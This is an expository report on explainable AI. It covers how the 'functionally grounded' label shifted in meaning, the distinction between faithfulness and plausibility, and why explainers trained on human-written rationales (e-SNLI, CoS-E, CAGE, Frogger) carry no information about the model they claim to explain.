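# Functional groundedness of explanations: whether an explanation reflects what a model computes

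## What it means for an explanation to be grounded in a model

An explanation of an AI model's answer is functionally grounded if it reflects what the model computed to produce that answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field concerned with making models understandable to people, distinguish this from whether readers find an explanation clear, convincing or useful. An explanation that has little to do with the model can still fully satisfy readers, and they usually have no way of noticing. This matters wherever someone acts on the stated reasons, such as when a clinician checks what a diagnosis is based on or a bank tells an applicant why it refused a loan.

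*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, uses a one-line film review as a running example: "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". The review comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single-sentence reviews that human annotators labelled by sentiment. In the example, a hypothetical classifier gives the review a 0.91 probability of being positive. One explanation for this output might highlight the words "best" and "unpredictable". Another might be the sentence "The reviewer thinks no comedy this year was better." Both look sensible, and a person who had never seen the classifier could have written either.

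The classifier here is the *target model*, the model whose answers someone wants explained. The *explainer* is whatever produces the explanation, which may be a person, a second model or the target model itself. A *rationale* is a reason the explainer gives for an answer, either as highlighted words or as free text. A functionally grounded rationale has to reflect a long chain of arithmetic. A neural network turns the words into lists of numbers, and its layers transform those numbers in turn until the last layer produces the 0.91. The numbers in between are the network's *activations*.

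Highlighting often comes from an *attribution method*, a procedure that scores how much each part of the input influenced the answer. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the numbers encoding each word change. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the gradient is the weight itself and the score is exactly right. For a neural network, the gradient is accurate only for very small changes to that one input. LIME instead runs the classifier on many altered copies of the review, for example with words masked, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses its weights as the scores. SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory, scores each word by its average contribution across all combinations of the other words. The comedy review splits into eight units (the "'s" counts as one), which makes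 256 combinations. A review of thirty units has more than a billion, so in practice SHAP approximates the scores.

These methods are *post hoc*, meaning that they are applied to a model that has already been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) does this for a network that detects students "gaming" an algebra tutoring program, for instance by guessing or by extracting answers from its hints. The only learned numbers in the network make up short patterns of student actions. Training pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1, so that each one marks a feature of an action as absent or present. The network flags a student when a sequence of actions matches a pattern, so the patterns fully describe the model. Nobody knows how to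 do this for a large language model. For that reason, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, prefer readable models where they are feasible but concede that post-hoc methods are often the only option.

### Three kinds of evaluation

There are several ways to test which of two explanations is better. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted them by whether people take part in the test and how realistic their task is.

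In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the explanations. If the explanations are supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers look at the diagnoses doctors make with them. For a system that gives homework hints, they look at the students' later test scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to use as a baseline how much an explanation produced by a human helps with the same task. This method gives strong evidence but is expensive.

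*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but gives them a task simple enough for lay participants. They might see both explanations of the comedy verdict and choose the better one. They might do forward simulation, which means seeing a review with an explanation and predicting the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The person or model that predicts is called a *simulator*. Participants might also say what change to the review would flip the verdict.

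*Functionally grounded* evaluation, in its original sense, involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property that a computer can measure, such as sparsity, and uses it as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. A linear classifier that puts weight on twenty words is sparser than one that puts weight on twenty thousand, and a person may be able to read it. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they allowed exceptions for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They left open the problem of which proxies suit which applications.

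Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. In 56% of the papers the researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 11% they ran a study with users. These percentages are rough because the language model agreed with a human reading in 88% of 25 spot checks. A related complaint is that researchers keep improving their scores on automatic measures without checking whether a better score helps anyone do a task.

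### How the phrase changed its meaning

An explanation is sparse when there is little to read, and one can measure that without checking whether the explanation is true of the model. A highlight on a single word is about as sparse as an explanation gets, but that word may have made no difference to the classifier's output. So an explanation could do very well under functionally grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim meant it, and still be wrong about the model.

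Madsen and colleagues use all three labels and credit them to Doshi-Velez and Kim, but their survey defines functionally grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model, which they say most people call faithfulness. Many tests of faithfulness run without human subjects, so they came to be grouped with measures of sparsity. Moshkovitz and colleagues still list sparsity and faithfulness scores together as functionally grounded, although the two support quite different conclusions.

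Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, kept the older meaning of "functionally grounded" but drew nearly the opposite lesson. They think functionally grounded evaluation makes it hard to claim anything about an explanation's faithfulness or its intelligibility, meaning how well the intended users understand it. Perhaps the only thing it measures well is stability, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, which they treat as only a precondition of faithfulness. To assess faithfulness itself, they turn to forward simulation with human subjects, reasoning that if people who have only the explanation can predict what the model will do, the explanation must contain accurate information about the model.

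The survey therefore uses the phrase to mean faithfulness, while the framework uses it for the weakest evidence of faithfulness. Most of this disagreement is about terminology, but Pinto and Paquette are also too pessimistic about tests without people. A researcher can scramble a model's weights and see whether the explanations change, which bears directly on faithfulness and requires no participants.

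From here on, this report uses *functionally grounded* in the later sense, to mean that an explanation reflects what the target model computes. It uses "functionally grounded in the 2017 sense" for the older meaning. *Human-grounded* keeps the meaning Doshi-Velez and Kim gave it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, so judging it requires examining the model. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation, which has to be judged from their responses.

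*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. The first is a copy of all the model's weights, which is a perfectly faithful explanation but persuades nobody. In the second, someone asks people which words would decide the matter for them and presents their answers as the reasons for the model's verdict. Those people will find the explanation perfectly plausible, though it has no connection with the model. An explainer trained on explanations that people wrote comes close to this second case.

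In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small networks of a kind that language models have since replaced. Each had an attention mechanism, a component that gives every word a weight when the network combines them. Given a review that included the words "what a waste of time", one network returned 0.01, a near-certain prediction that the review was negative. Much of the attention fell on "waste", so a heat map of the weights seems to explain the output. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different weights that would leave the output unchanged. They found a set that favoured "was" and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

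Other researchers disputed what follows from this. The verdict barely depended on where the weight went, so the heat map was poor evidence of what had produced the verdict, even though the trained network did put its weight on "waste" and the odd weights came from the experimenters. The heat map appealed to readers because of what they already knew about the word "waste".

Attention was a special disappointment because many people had considered it inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg use it as their cautionary example. They write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and they want methods described this way to be tested like post-hoc ones. The warning also applies to the tutoring network, although the claim is much stronger there because the model contains so little besides the learned patterns. Pinto and Paquette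 designed a questionnaire to check this claim, in which people look at the patterns and a record of five student actions and predict whether the network will flag the student.

An explanation can also be faithful but hard to believe. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) provides an example from GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that are tiny by present standards. In these models, sentiment lies largely along a single direction in the activations, from negative to positive. The researchers took reviews containing at least one comma, all of which a Pythia model had classified correctly, and erased this direction at every word and punctuation mark. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Erasing random directions changed almost nothing. Erasing the sentiment direction only at the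 commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, because the model stored part of the sentiment of the preceding words there. A faithful explanation of the model's classifications would therefore have to mention punctuation, but few readers would accept "because of the comma" as a reason for calling a film bad.

An implausible explanation can therefore have two causes, as Lyu and colleagues point out. If the explanation highlights "the" and "a", the classifier may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data, or it may depend on "awesome", as a person would, and the attribution method is wrong. Examining the explanation more closely won't show which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also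 rule out human-provided correct answers, because a method has to be able to explain the model's mistakes.

The difference matters most when the model is wrong. Another review in the survey by Madsen and colleagues reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". It is negative, but their imagined classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.18. Suppose the word "handsome" caused the error. A faithful explanation would point to "handsome", which is a bad reason for the classification but is what a developer needs to know. A plausible one would make the best available case for calling the review positive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, identifies this second kind as the concern, since people often find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads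 a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

Usefulness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the answers with the silly highlighting, and they make better decisions. The system would do well in an application-grounded evaluation, and every one of its highlights is false. (It is a little unlucky that they chose punctuation to stand for obvious nonsense, given what turned up in Pythia's commas three years later.)

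### What an explanation has to leave out

A copy of all the weights fails as an explanation because nobody can use it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes how people pick "one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number of causes" and treat those as the explanation. An explanation that suits human readers must therefore leave out most of what the model did. Madsen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more abstract explanation, such as a sentence instead of highlighted words, is typically easier to understand but may reflect the model less.

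Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point by counting. Highlighting can produce only 256 different explanations of the comedy review, since each of its eight units is either marked or not. A network could arrive at 0.91 in far more ways, so different computations must share an explanation, and for some inputs the explanation will not match the computation. They infer that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input, because looking for one counterexample after another to declare each method unfaithful is a waste of effort.

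An explanation that highlights "best" but omits a contribution from "unpredictable" is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than highlighting a word that had no effect. How much an explanation can acceptably leave out depends on its use. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram but doesn't help the radiologist, who had already found the lesion, with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

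Selection also makes faithfulness harder to measure, because a short explanation leaves its own claim vague. Does highlighting "best" mean that this word was enough for the verdict, or that the verdict needed it? Researchers have a measure for each reading. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's probability when one keeps only the highlighted words, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when one deletes them, and here a large drop is good. With invented numbers for the comedy review, the two can disagree:

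| Highlighted word | Probability with this word alone | Probability without this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03 | 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 |
| "unpredictable" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.91 − 0.60 = 0.31 |

"Best" is the more faithful explanation when measured by sufficiency, but "unpredictable" is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and a third, which compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change. On their account, everyone shares the same general idea of faithfulness, accurate representation of what the model does, but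 this idea leaves open which comparisons should count. They don't conclude that one measure is right and the others are wrong.

Faithfulness has the same problem with proxies that Doshi-Velez and Kim raised about sparsity. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Calling an explanation "faithful" therefore means little without naming the test. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can narrow the choice, and they try this out on loan refusals. American law requires a creditor who turns down an applicant to state the principal reasons, and those must be the real reasons. The researchers took a procedure that a US bank had proposed for picking these reasons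 and asked which of its choices could be justified by the purpose of the required notice. Some could, but others had no better support than the mathematical properties of the method.

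## Why training on people's explanations teaches people's reasoning

Researchers have trained many explainers on text from people who had never seen the target model. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) catalogued 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks. In more than 90% of them, people supplied the explanations, usually to justify the correct answer. A main use of these datasets is training models to explain their own predictions.

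### What the annotators saw

One of the largest sets of people's explanations, e-SNLI, builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for how they relate. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and *contradicts* it if the two can't both be true. Otherwise the pair is *neutral*. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, explain the labels.

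A worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and wrote an explanation based on those words, with no classifier involved at any stage. In one example, the premise was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis had the adult walking away empty-handed. The label was contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

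The researchers asked workers to focus on the non-obvious parts of a pair and to write explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." For neutral pairs, they let workers highlight words only in the hypothesis. These rules are sensible, but an explainer trained on this data will learn them along with the workers' reasoning.

Many workers relied on formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues detected such formulas in 11% of the explanations and had those explanations rewritten. They then graded a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and almost 20% for entailment. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) cites an entry whose hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival" and whose whole explanation is "The men are attending the festival."

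In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built the Common Sense Explanations set (CoS-E) in much the same way, adding explanations to a multiple-choice quiz about everyday knowledge. Workers saw a question, the possible answers and the correct one, then answered "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" came from the answer key, not from a model.

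The first version of CoS-E has 8,560 explanations for questions with three choices, and the second has 10,962 for questions with five. A single worker wrote each explanation. The researchers rejected explanations under four words and removed obviously formulaic ones, but many poor explanations remained. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) judged that 88.45% of the 1,221 explanations in the second version's development set added no background knowledge. For a question asking why a person would like a large house, where the answer is "lots of space", the worker's explanation was "This word is most relevant".

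More careful annotation fixes much of this. ECQA, a later set of explanations for the same questions as CoS-E, covers the wrong options as well as the right one. When Sun and colleagues had people compare the two sets on 120 questions, the raters found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. But the ECQA writers were also explaining answers they had been given, so an explainer trained on their work would write better justifications of the answers and still have no information about the target model.

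*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) also applied this approach to an agent that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog through traffic and across floating logs. The researchers recorded 60 people playing the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it aloud. They used over 2,000 of these explained actions to train a network of the kind then common in machine translation. Its input was a string of symbols for the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, and its output was a sentence. The input describes the game and doesn't include the values by which a trained agent ranks its moves, although the paper describes the method as translating an agent's internal state into language.

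To evaluate the sentences, 128 people watched five videos, each showing a move. Each video came with a generated rationale, the best human one and a random one from the collection. Participants rated how far each rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, justified the action and helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four measures and lower than the best human ones. All four measure plausibility. Human players had made the moves in the videos, so there was no artificial agent's behaviour for participants to understand.

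A second experiment compared two versions of the explainer on the same moves. One version received only a seven-by-seven window around the frog and tended to write about the next step. The other received the whole board and wrote about longer plans. Asked which version made them more confident in the agent, participants chose the whole-board version by 48 to 15, and some credited the agent with thinking ahead. But the moves were identical, so they had noticed a difference between the explainers. Ehsan and colleagues also found that a simple learning agent plays the game well with a limited window. The favoured rationales could cite logs that this agent couldn't detect.

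### The argument in symbols

Write *x* for an input, *y* for the answer and *e* for the explanation that a person wrote. Call the explainer's weights φ and the target model's weights θ. Training adjusts φ to minimise

L(φ) = −Σ log p(e | x, y; φ)

where the sum runs over all the examples in the dataset. The explainer assigns a probability to the annotator's sentence, one word at a time, and the penalty grows as that probability shrinks. A word to which it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss is lowest when the explainer predicts as well as it can what an annotator would write about this input and this answer.

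The target model's weights, θ, appear nowhere in the formula. Someone could train the explainer before the target model existed and get the same result. When someone later connects the two, the target model computes *y* from *x*, and the explainer turns *x* and *y* into a sentence. The weights can influence the sentence only through *y*, and therefore

p(e | x, y, θ) = p(e | x, y)

Given the input *x* and the answer *y*, the mutual information between the explanation *e* and the target model's weights θ is zero, so anyone who already has the input and the answer learns nothing about the weights from the explanation. It is a *model-independent explanation*, one that would stay the same if another model that gives the same answer replaced the target. A bigger explainer only gets better at predicting annotators, which makes its explanations more plausible but no more informative about the target.

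Suppose two classifiers judge the premise "A boy kicks a ball across a field" against the hypothesis "A boy is sleeping" (an invented pair in the style of SNLI). One compares the two sentences. The other ignores the premise and returns "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" or "nobody".

| | Comparing classifier | Keyword classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the pair | contradiction | contradiction |
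| Explanation | "A boy cannot kick a ball while sleeping" | "A boy cannot kick a ball while sleeping" |
| Verdict if the premise becomes "A boy is napping on a sofa" | entailment | contradiction |

The explanation is about right for the comparing classifier and wrong for the keyword classifier, whose verdict doesn't depend on the ball. A reader who thinks the two classifiers are equally likely to be in use can't tell from the explanation which one is, because the explainer is just as likely to write it for either. If that probability is 0.2, Bayes' rule gives each classifier a probability of (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as before the reader saw the explanation.

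The keyword classifier is only a slight exaggeration. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that received only the hypotheses, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. In SNLI, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" appears mostly in entailments.

A model-independent explanation can still be true. If most good classifiers work the way people describe, the explainer will often be right. But we have to study classifiers to find out whether they do, because the explanation would be the same either way. The argument also takes the trained explainer as given. Two models trained on the same human text may share habits, so an explanation from one gives some evidence about the habits of the other. But that evidence is about models with that kind of training in general, and the explainer could have provided it without any connection to the model being explained.

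### Why querying the model many times is different

Changing the premise and running the two classifiers again can tell them apart, as the last row of the table shows. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP do this systematically. Madsen and colleagues put SHAP in the same column of their overview as a typical human-trained explainer, because both need only the target model's outputs, not its weights. But the human-trained explainer receives only one output, which the reader also has. A verdict with three options can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. SHAP can run up to 256 versions of an eight-unit text and so collect up to 406 bits, though in practice it collects far fewer because the outputs overlap so much. The extra outputs depend on θ in ways that the single verdict doesn't reveal, so the equation above no longer holds.

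Other methods rewrite the text. MiCE edits an input step by step until the target model's prediction flips, using the gradient to choose which words to replace. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. Changing "best" to "worst" in the comedy review lowers the probability of a positive prediction from 0.91 to 0.59, and then changing "unpredictable" to "predictable" lowers it to 0.04. The edits stop when this model's prediction flips, so they reflect something about the model. Madsen and colleagues warn that some methods of this type are less closely tied to the model. Polyjuice, which also generates altered texts, depends on it only weakly, and contrast sets, which are collections of altered examples, can be entirely independent of it.

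Querying a model makes a faithful explanation possible, but an attribution method can still misread what it collects.

### Ways of connecting an explainer to a model

The equation holds for an explainer that is separate from the target model and receives at most the model's answer. Researchers have tried other ways of connecting the two, and the argument doesn't rule out all of them.

| Connection | Result of the argument |
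|---|---|
| A separate explainer receives the input alone | Defeated: the explanation cannot even depend on which answer the model gave |
| A separate explainer receives the input and the answer | Defeated: the explanation depends on the model only through the answer |
| One network produces both answer and explanation from shared weights | Unproven: the explanation could reflect the computation, but the training does not require it |
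| The explanation comes first and the model reads it before answering | Unproven: the answer may depend on the explanation, and someone has to test whether it does |

Camburu and colleagues built an early *self-rationalising model*, meaning a model trained to output both an answer and an explanation of it. One part of the network encodes the premise and the hypothesis as numbers. A classifier and a sentence writer both work from that encoding, and the sentence writer also receives the classifier's label as its first word. The training loss combines the two jobs:

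L(total) = α L(label) + (1 − α) L(explanation)

Label accuracy was highest with α = 0.6. At this setting, the target model's weights appear in the explanation loss because that loss also trains the shared encoder, so the formal argument fails. But L(explanation) still measures the distance from what an annotator wrote, and the network can do well on both terms by computing the label one way and the human-sounding sentence another.

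The results are consistent with that. Label accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. On a standard measure of word overlap, the generated explanations matched the annotators' about as well as the annotators' matched each other (22.40 compared with 22.51). But when the researchers read the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, only 34.68% of the explanations given with correct labels were correct. An incorrect explanation given with a correct label could accurately reflect bad reasoning by the classifier, or the part of the network that generates explanations may have produced a bad one.

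*WT5* used a single language model to make predictions and explain them, and got much better explanations, in many cases as good as people's. But *WT5?!* (2020), the paper that introduced it, concedes that nothing guarantees that an explanation gives the specific reasons for a prediction, and that the model could make up something reasonable-sounding. The same applies to a chatbot today that explains its own previous answer, since the same weights produce the answer and the explanation.

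Camburu and colleagues also tried putting the explanation first, which seems like a solution. One network wrote an explanation, and a second chose the label after seeing only that explanation. Label accuracy dropped by about two points, but in the better version 64.27% of the explanations with correct labels were correct. The researchers concluded that one could have more trust that the model produced a correct label for the right reasons.

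Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagree in *NILE*. They argue that the first network must already have worked out the correct label before it can write an explanation of it. Annotators also phrase their explanations differently for each label, so the second network can infer the label from the phrasing. For example, "just because" suggests a neutral pair, whatever comes after it. Camburu and colleagues had themselves found that a network could recover the label from an annotator's explanation alone 96.83% of the time. If Kumar and Talukdar are right, the explanation passes on a decision that the first network has already made, and its content may not have influenced that decision.

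NILE, Kumar and Talukdar's own system, doesn't need to choose a label before generating explanations. It has three explanation generators, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, and each is trained only on human explanations of its label. For every premise and hypothesis, each generator produces an explanation supporting its label. Another network then scores the three labels using the premise, the hypothesis and the explanations. Because this network takes the explanations as input, a researcher can alter them and see whether the predicted label changes.

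Kumar and Talukdar tested whether their network used the content of explanations by swapping each one for a random explanation written for the same label but about a different pair of sentences. This kept the phrasing typical of the label but made the content irrelevant. In an early version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the network made little use of what the explanations said about the pair. The researchers then added training examples in which the real explanation had to score higher than one written for another pair. After this, swapping the explanations cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the level of guessing.

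Readers would not have noticed the difference. Five annotators judged explanations for 100 pairs, and on average they accepted 80.8 from the early version, which mostly ignored the content of its explanations, and 82.4 from the improved version, which used it. They accepted 81.4 from a comparison system in which an ordinary classifier chose the label and NILE supplied the matching explanation afterwards. A sufficiency test, which gives the model only the explanations as input, would also have misled them. The early version still got 69.4% right and the improved one 46.1%, so the version that relied less on its explanations looked more faithful.

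NILE's result is evidence that the verdict depends on the explanations, but it covers only that step. It doesn't show why each model generated the explanation it did. All three explanations can affect the verdict, but the user reads only the winning one. The scoring network might also respond to features of the text that a reader would overlook.

### CAGE with and without the answer

Rajani and colleagues used CoS-E to train two versions of Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE), one with access to the answer and one without. Both were versions of OpenAI's first GPT model. In the *reasoning* setting, the model received the question and the choices, followed by "commonsense says", and learned to continue with the annotator's explanation. In the *rationalisation* setting, it also received the answer, and the prompt ended with "because" instead. The answer was the correct one during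 training and would be the target model's prediction in use.

Reasoning was meant mainly to help answer more questions correctly, while rationalisation was supposed to make a model's predictions easier to interpret. With reasoning, a second model, BERT, received the generated explanation along with the question, and its accuracy on the development set rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. On the harder version with five choices, the same method did slightly worse than plain BERT, 55.7% against 56.7%.

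Rajani and colleagues found that the explanations the model wrote with and without the answer were "often identical", or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they mentioned. For a question about where to put the food for a long hike, the model wrote without the answer that a backpack is a place to store food and supplies. With the answer, it wrote that a backpack is used to carry them. The researchers also showed people explanations without the question and had them guess the answer. People matched the model's answer 42% of the time with either kind of explanation. With the annotators' own explanations, they reached 52%.

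Madsen and colleagues based their criticism of the whole approach on this case. They point out that the answer is the only thing connecting a CAGE rationalisation to the target model, and if the explanations come out nearly the same without the answer, the explainer may not depend on the model at all. Because the annotators had no insight into the model, Madsen and colleagues argue that an explainer trained on their text "just learns about humans' thought processes".

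The criticism's stronger point is that the explanation depends on the target model only through the answer. This follows from how the system works, so no experiment could overturn it. The weaker point, that the answer itself hardly matters, is an empirical claim with thin evidence. Rajani and colleagues don't report how many explanations were identical. They print four examples, and the two versions don't match word for word in any of them. In one, the version with the answer just repeats the question.

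Another reason for the similarity is that the question is easy. Anyone can work out that hikers put food in a backpack, so an explainer that isn't given the answer will often reach it anyway and write the same sentence. A better test would be to give the explainer a wrong answer, such as "recycling center". If the explanation still argued for backpacks, the explainer would be ignoring the model's answer. An argument for recycling centers would show that the explainer was using the answer, but not why a model had chosen it.

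### Whether a rationale has to be accurate

In *Rationalization*, an earlier *Frogger* study, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They said outright that these explanations need not reflect the agent's true decision process. They collected 12 players' explanations of 225 moves, built a grammar that generated similar sentences, and trained their explainer on those sentences.

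Their defence starts from the observation that people often don't know why they did something, but when they give a plausible account, others accept it as some insight into their minds. An agent that explained itself this way would be easier for non-experts to work with and might gain their confidence and rapport. It could also explain itself in real time, and anyone who needed more accuracy could use other techniques. The researchers had people watch three robots play identically. One gave rationalisations, another only announced its moves, and the third reported numerical values. People found the rationalisations the most satisfying.

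This is a reasonable account of what makes people comfortable with a machine. But Ehsan and colleagues also want explanations to help when an agent fails, so that its operator can decide whether to give it more training or report a bug. Text that would be the same for any agent making the same move can't help the operator decide.

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that information about AI systems should suit its users, relate to the behavior they see, and be honest. They think generated rationales could do well on the first two criteria. They are wary about honesty because a system can produce a rationale that isn't accurate, and unfaithful rationales can deceive people even if nobody intends it. They want lay users to learn how much to trust such systems. That would help, but the *Frogger* ratings suggest it would be difficult, since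 participants gave good ratings to explanations generated without access to the reason for the action.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements a language model could be credited with: predicting a person's choice, generating a coherent and plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Explaining the choice requires evidence that the model's account tracks what actually produced it. Evidence for one achievement doesn't count as evidence for the next, so a system that predicted choices well and then wrote fluent rationales would do well on prediction and plausibility without explaining the choices. Wang discusses accounts of people's decisions, but the same reasoning applies to accounts of a model's decisions.

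Wang proposes that, to earn credit for explanation, a researcher must first say what the explanation is supposed to be right about, such as which information the decision used. The evidence must then rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result, such as a narrator that received only the outcome. It must also suit the kind of claim, and the researcher shouldn't extend the conclusion beyond the tasks and populations tested. The CAGE and *Frogger* explainers fail the second requirement because they are themselves such narrators. They do earn credit for generating rationales. Wang would also allow credit for suggesting hypotheses, which seems right here. "A boy cannot kick a ball while sleeping" is a decent first guess about a classifier, as long as someone tests it.

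### What people know about their own reasons

Annotators' explanations may not convey even their own reasoning, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Tan cites a classic 1977 psychology paper by Nisbett and Wilson, which suggests that people's reports about their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Tan also cites a later study of admissions decisions, in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that rested on illegitimate factors such as race. The stated reasons were the kind people would have for a fair decision, so they didn't reveal the real ones.

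In studies of *choice blindness*, experimenters secretly alter the outcome of a choice, and people then give convincing reasons for an option they did not pick. Wang uses this finding and Nisbett and Wilson's to warn, with language models in mind, that a fluent reason is weak evidence about a decision even when the speaker made that decision.

Tan adds that knowing an answer is easier than explaining it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. People also leave out steps that seem too obvious to state, which may be why annotators so often repeated the hypothesis when it plainly followed from the premise.

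The e-SNLI and CoS-E workers were further removed from their own reasoning than the people in these experiments, because they were justifying a label that came with the task. Tan observes that people can write explanations even for incorrect labels, which makes it hard to treat the text as a record of how anyone arrived at an answer. The explainer therefore learns how people justify an answer they have been given, and Madsen and colleagues are a little generous when they say it learns about human thought processes.

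For some tasks, even an annotator who understood their own reasoning perfectly couldn't help explain the model's. Tan distinguishes tasks where a model imitates human judgement, such as deciding whether one sentence entails another, from tasks where the labels come from the world, such as predicting which posts will become popular. When the labels come from the world, a model may find patterns that people don't recognise. An explainer trained on people's guesses about popularity would then be least informative where the model had found something new.

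### Rationales written by another language model

Human annotation is expensive, so researchers now often have a language model write the rationales. This changes only the source of *e* in the formula. The explainer learns to predict the rationale that the writing model would produce for an input and an answer, and the formula still doesn't include the target model's weights. The writing model may be far more fluent and consistent than crowdworkers, but it learned much of how to justify answers from human text, so the explainer still learns people's justifications indirectly.

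Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested this kind of training on 18 datasets. They used GPT-3.5 to write rationales for 20,000 training examples from each. They then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, to write a rationale before its answer, and compared it with a copy trained only on the answers. Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets overall. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7B are older models, but Zhu and colleagues saw the same mixed pattern with rationales from stronger models, including LLaMA-3.1-70B.

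Zhu and colleagues kept a rationale only if it led to the correct answer, trying up to ten times for each example. This filter removes rationales that lead to wrong answers, but it keeps bad arguments for right answers and good arguments unrelated to how the smaller model would solve the problem. The smaller model writes its rationale before its answer, so the answer can depend on the rationale, and the gains in mathematics suggest that it does there. The losses elsewhere show that imitating another model's reasons can make performance worse. The researchers measured accuracy and how well the model's confidence matched it, neither of which tests whether a particular rationale reflects what the smaller model computed.

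The conclusion changes if the target model also writes the rationales. The explanations then come from the weights they are supposed to explain, so they could be faithful, but this is unproven, as in the other shared-weight cases. A more direct remedy is to replace *e* with descriptions of what the target model computes, which is the aim of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The loss would then depend on θ, because a different target model would need different explanations.

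## How well human rationales match what models respond to

People's reasons for a label may still happen to describe how a particular model chooses that label. If people give their reasons by highlighting words, a researcher can easily check this by deleting those words and running the model again.

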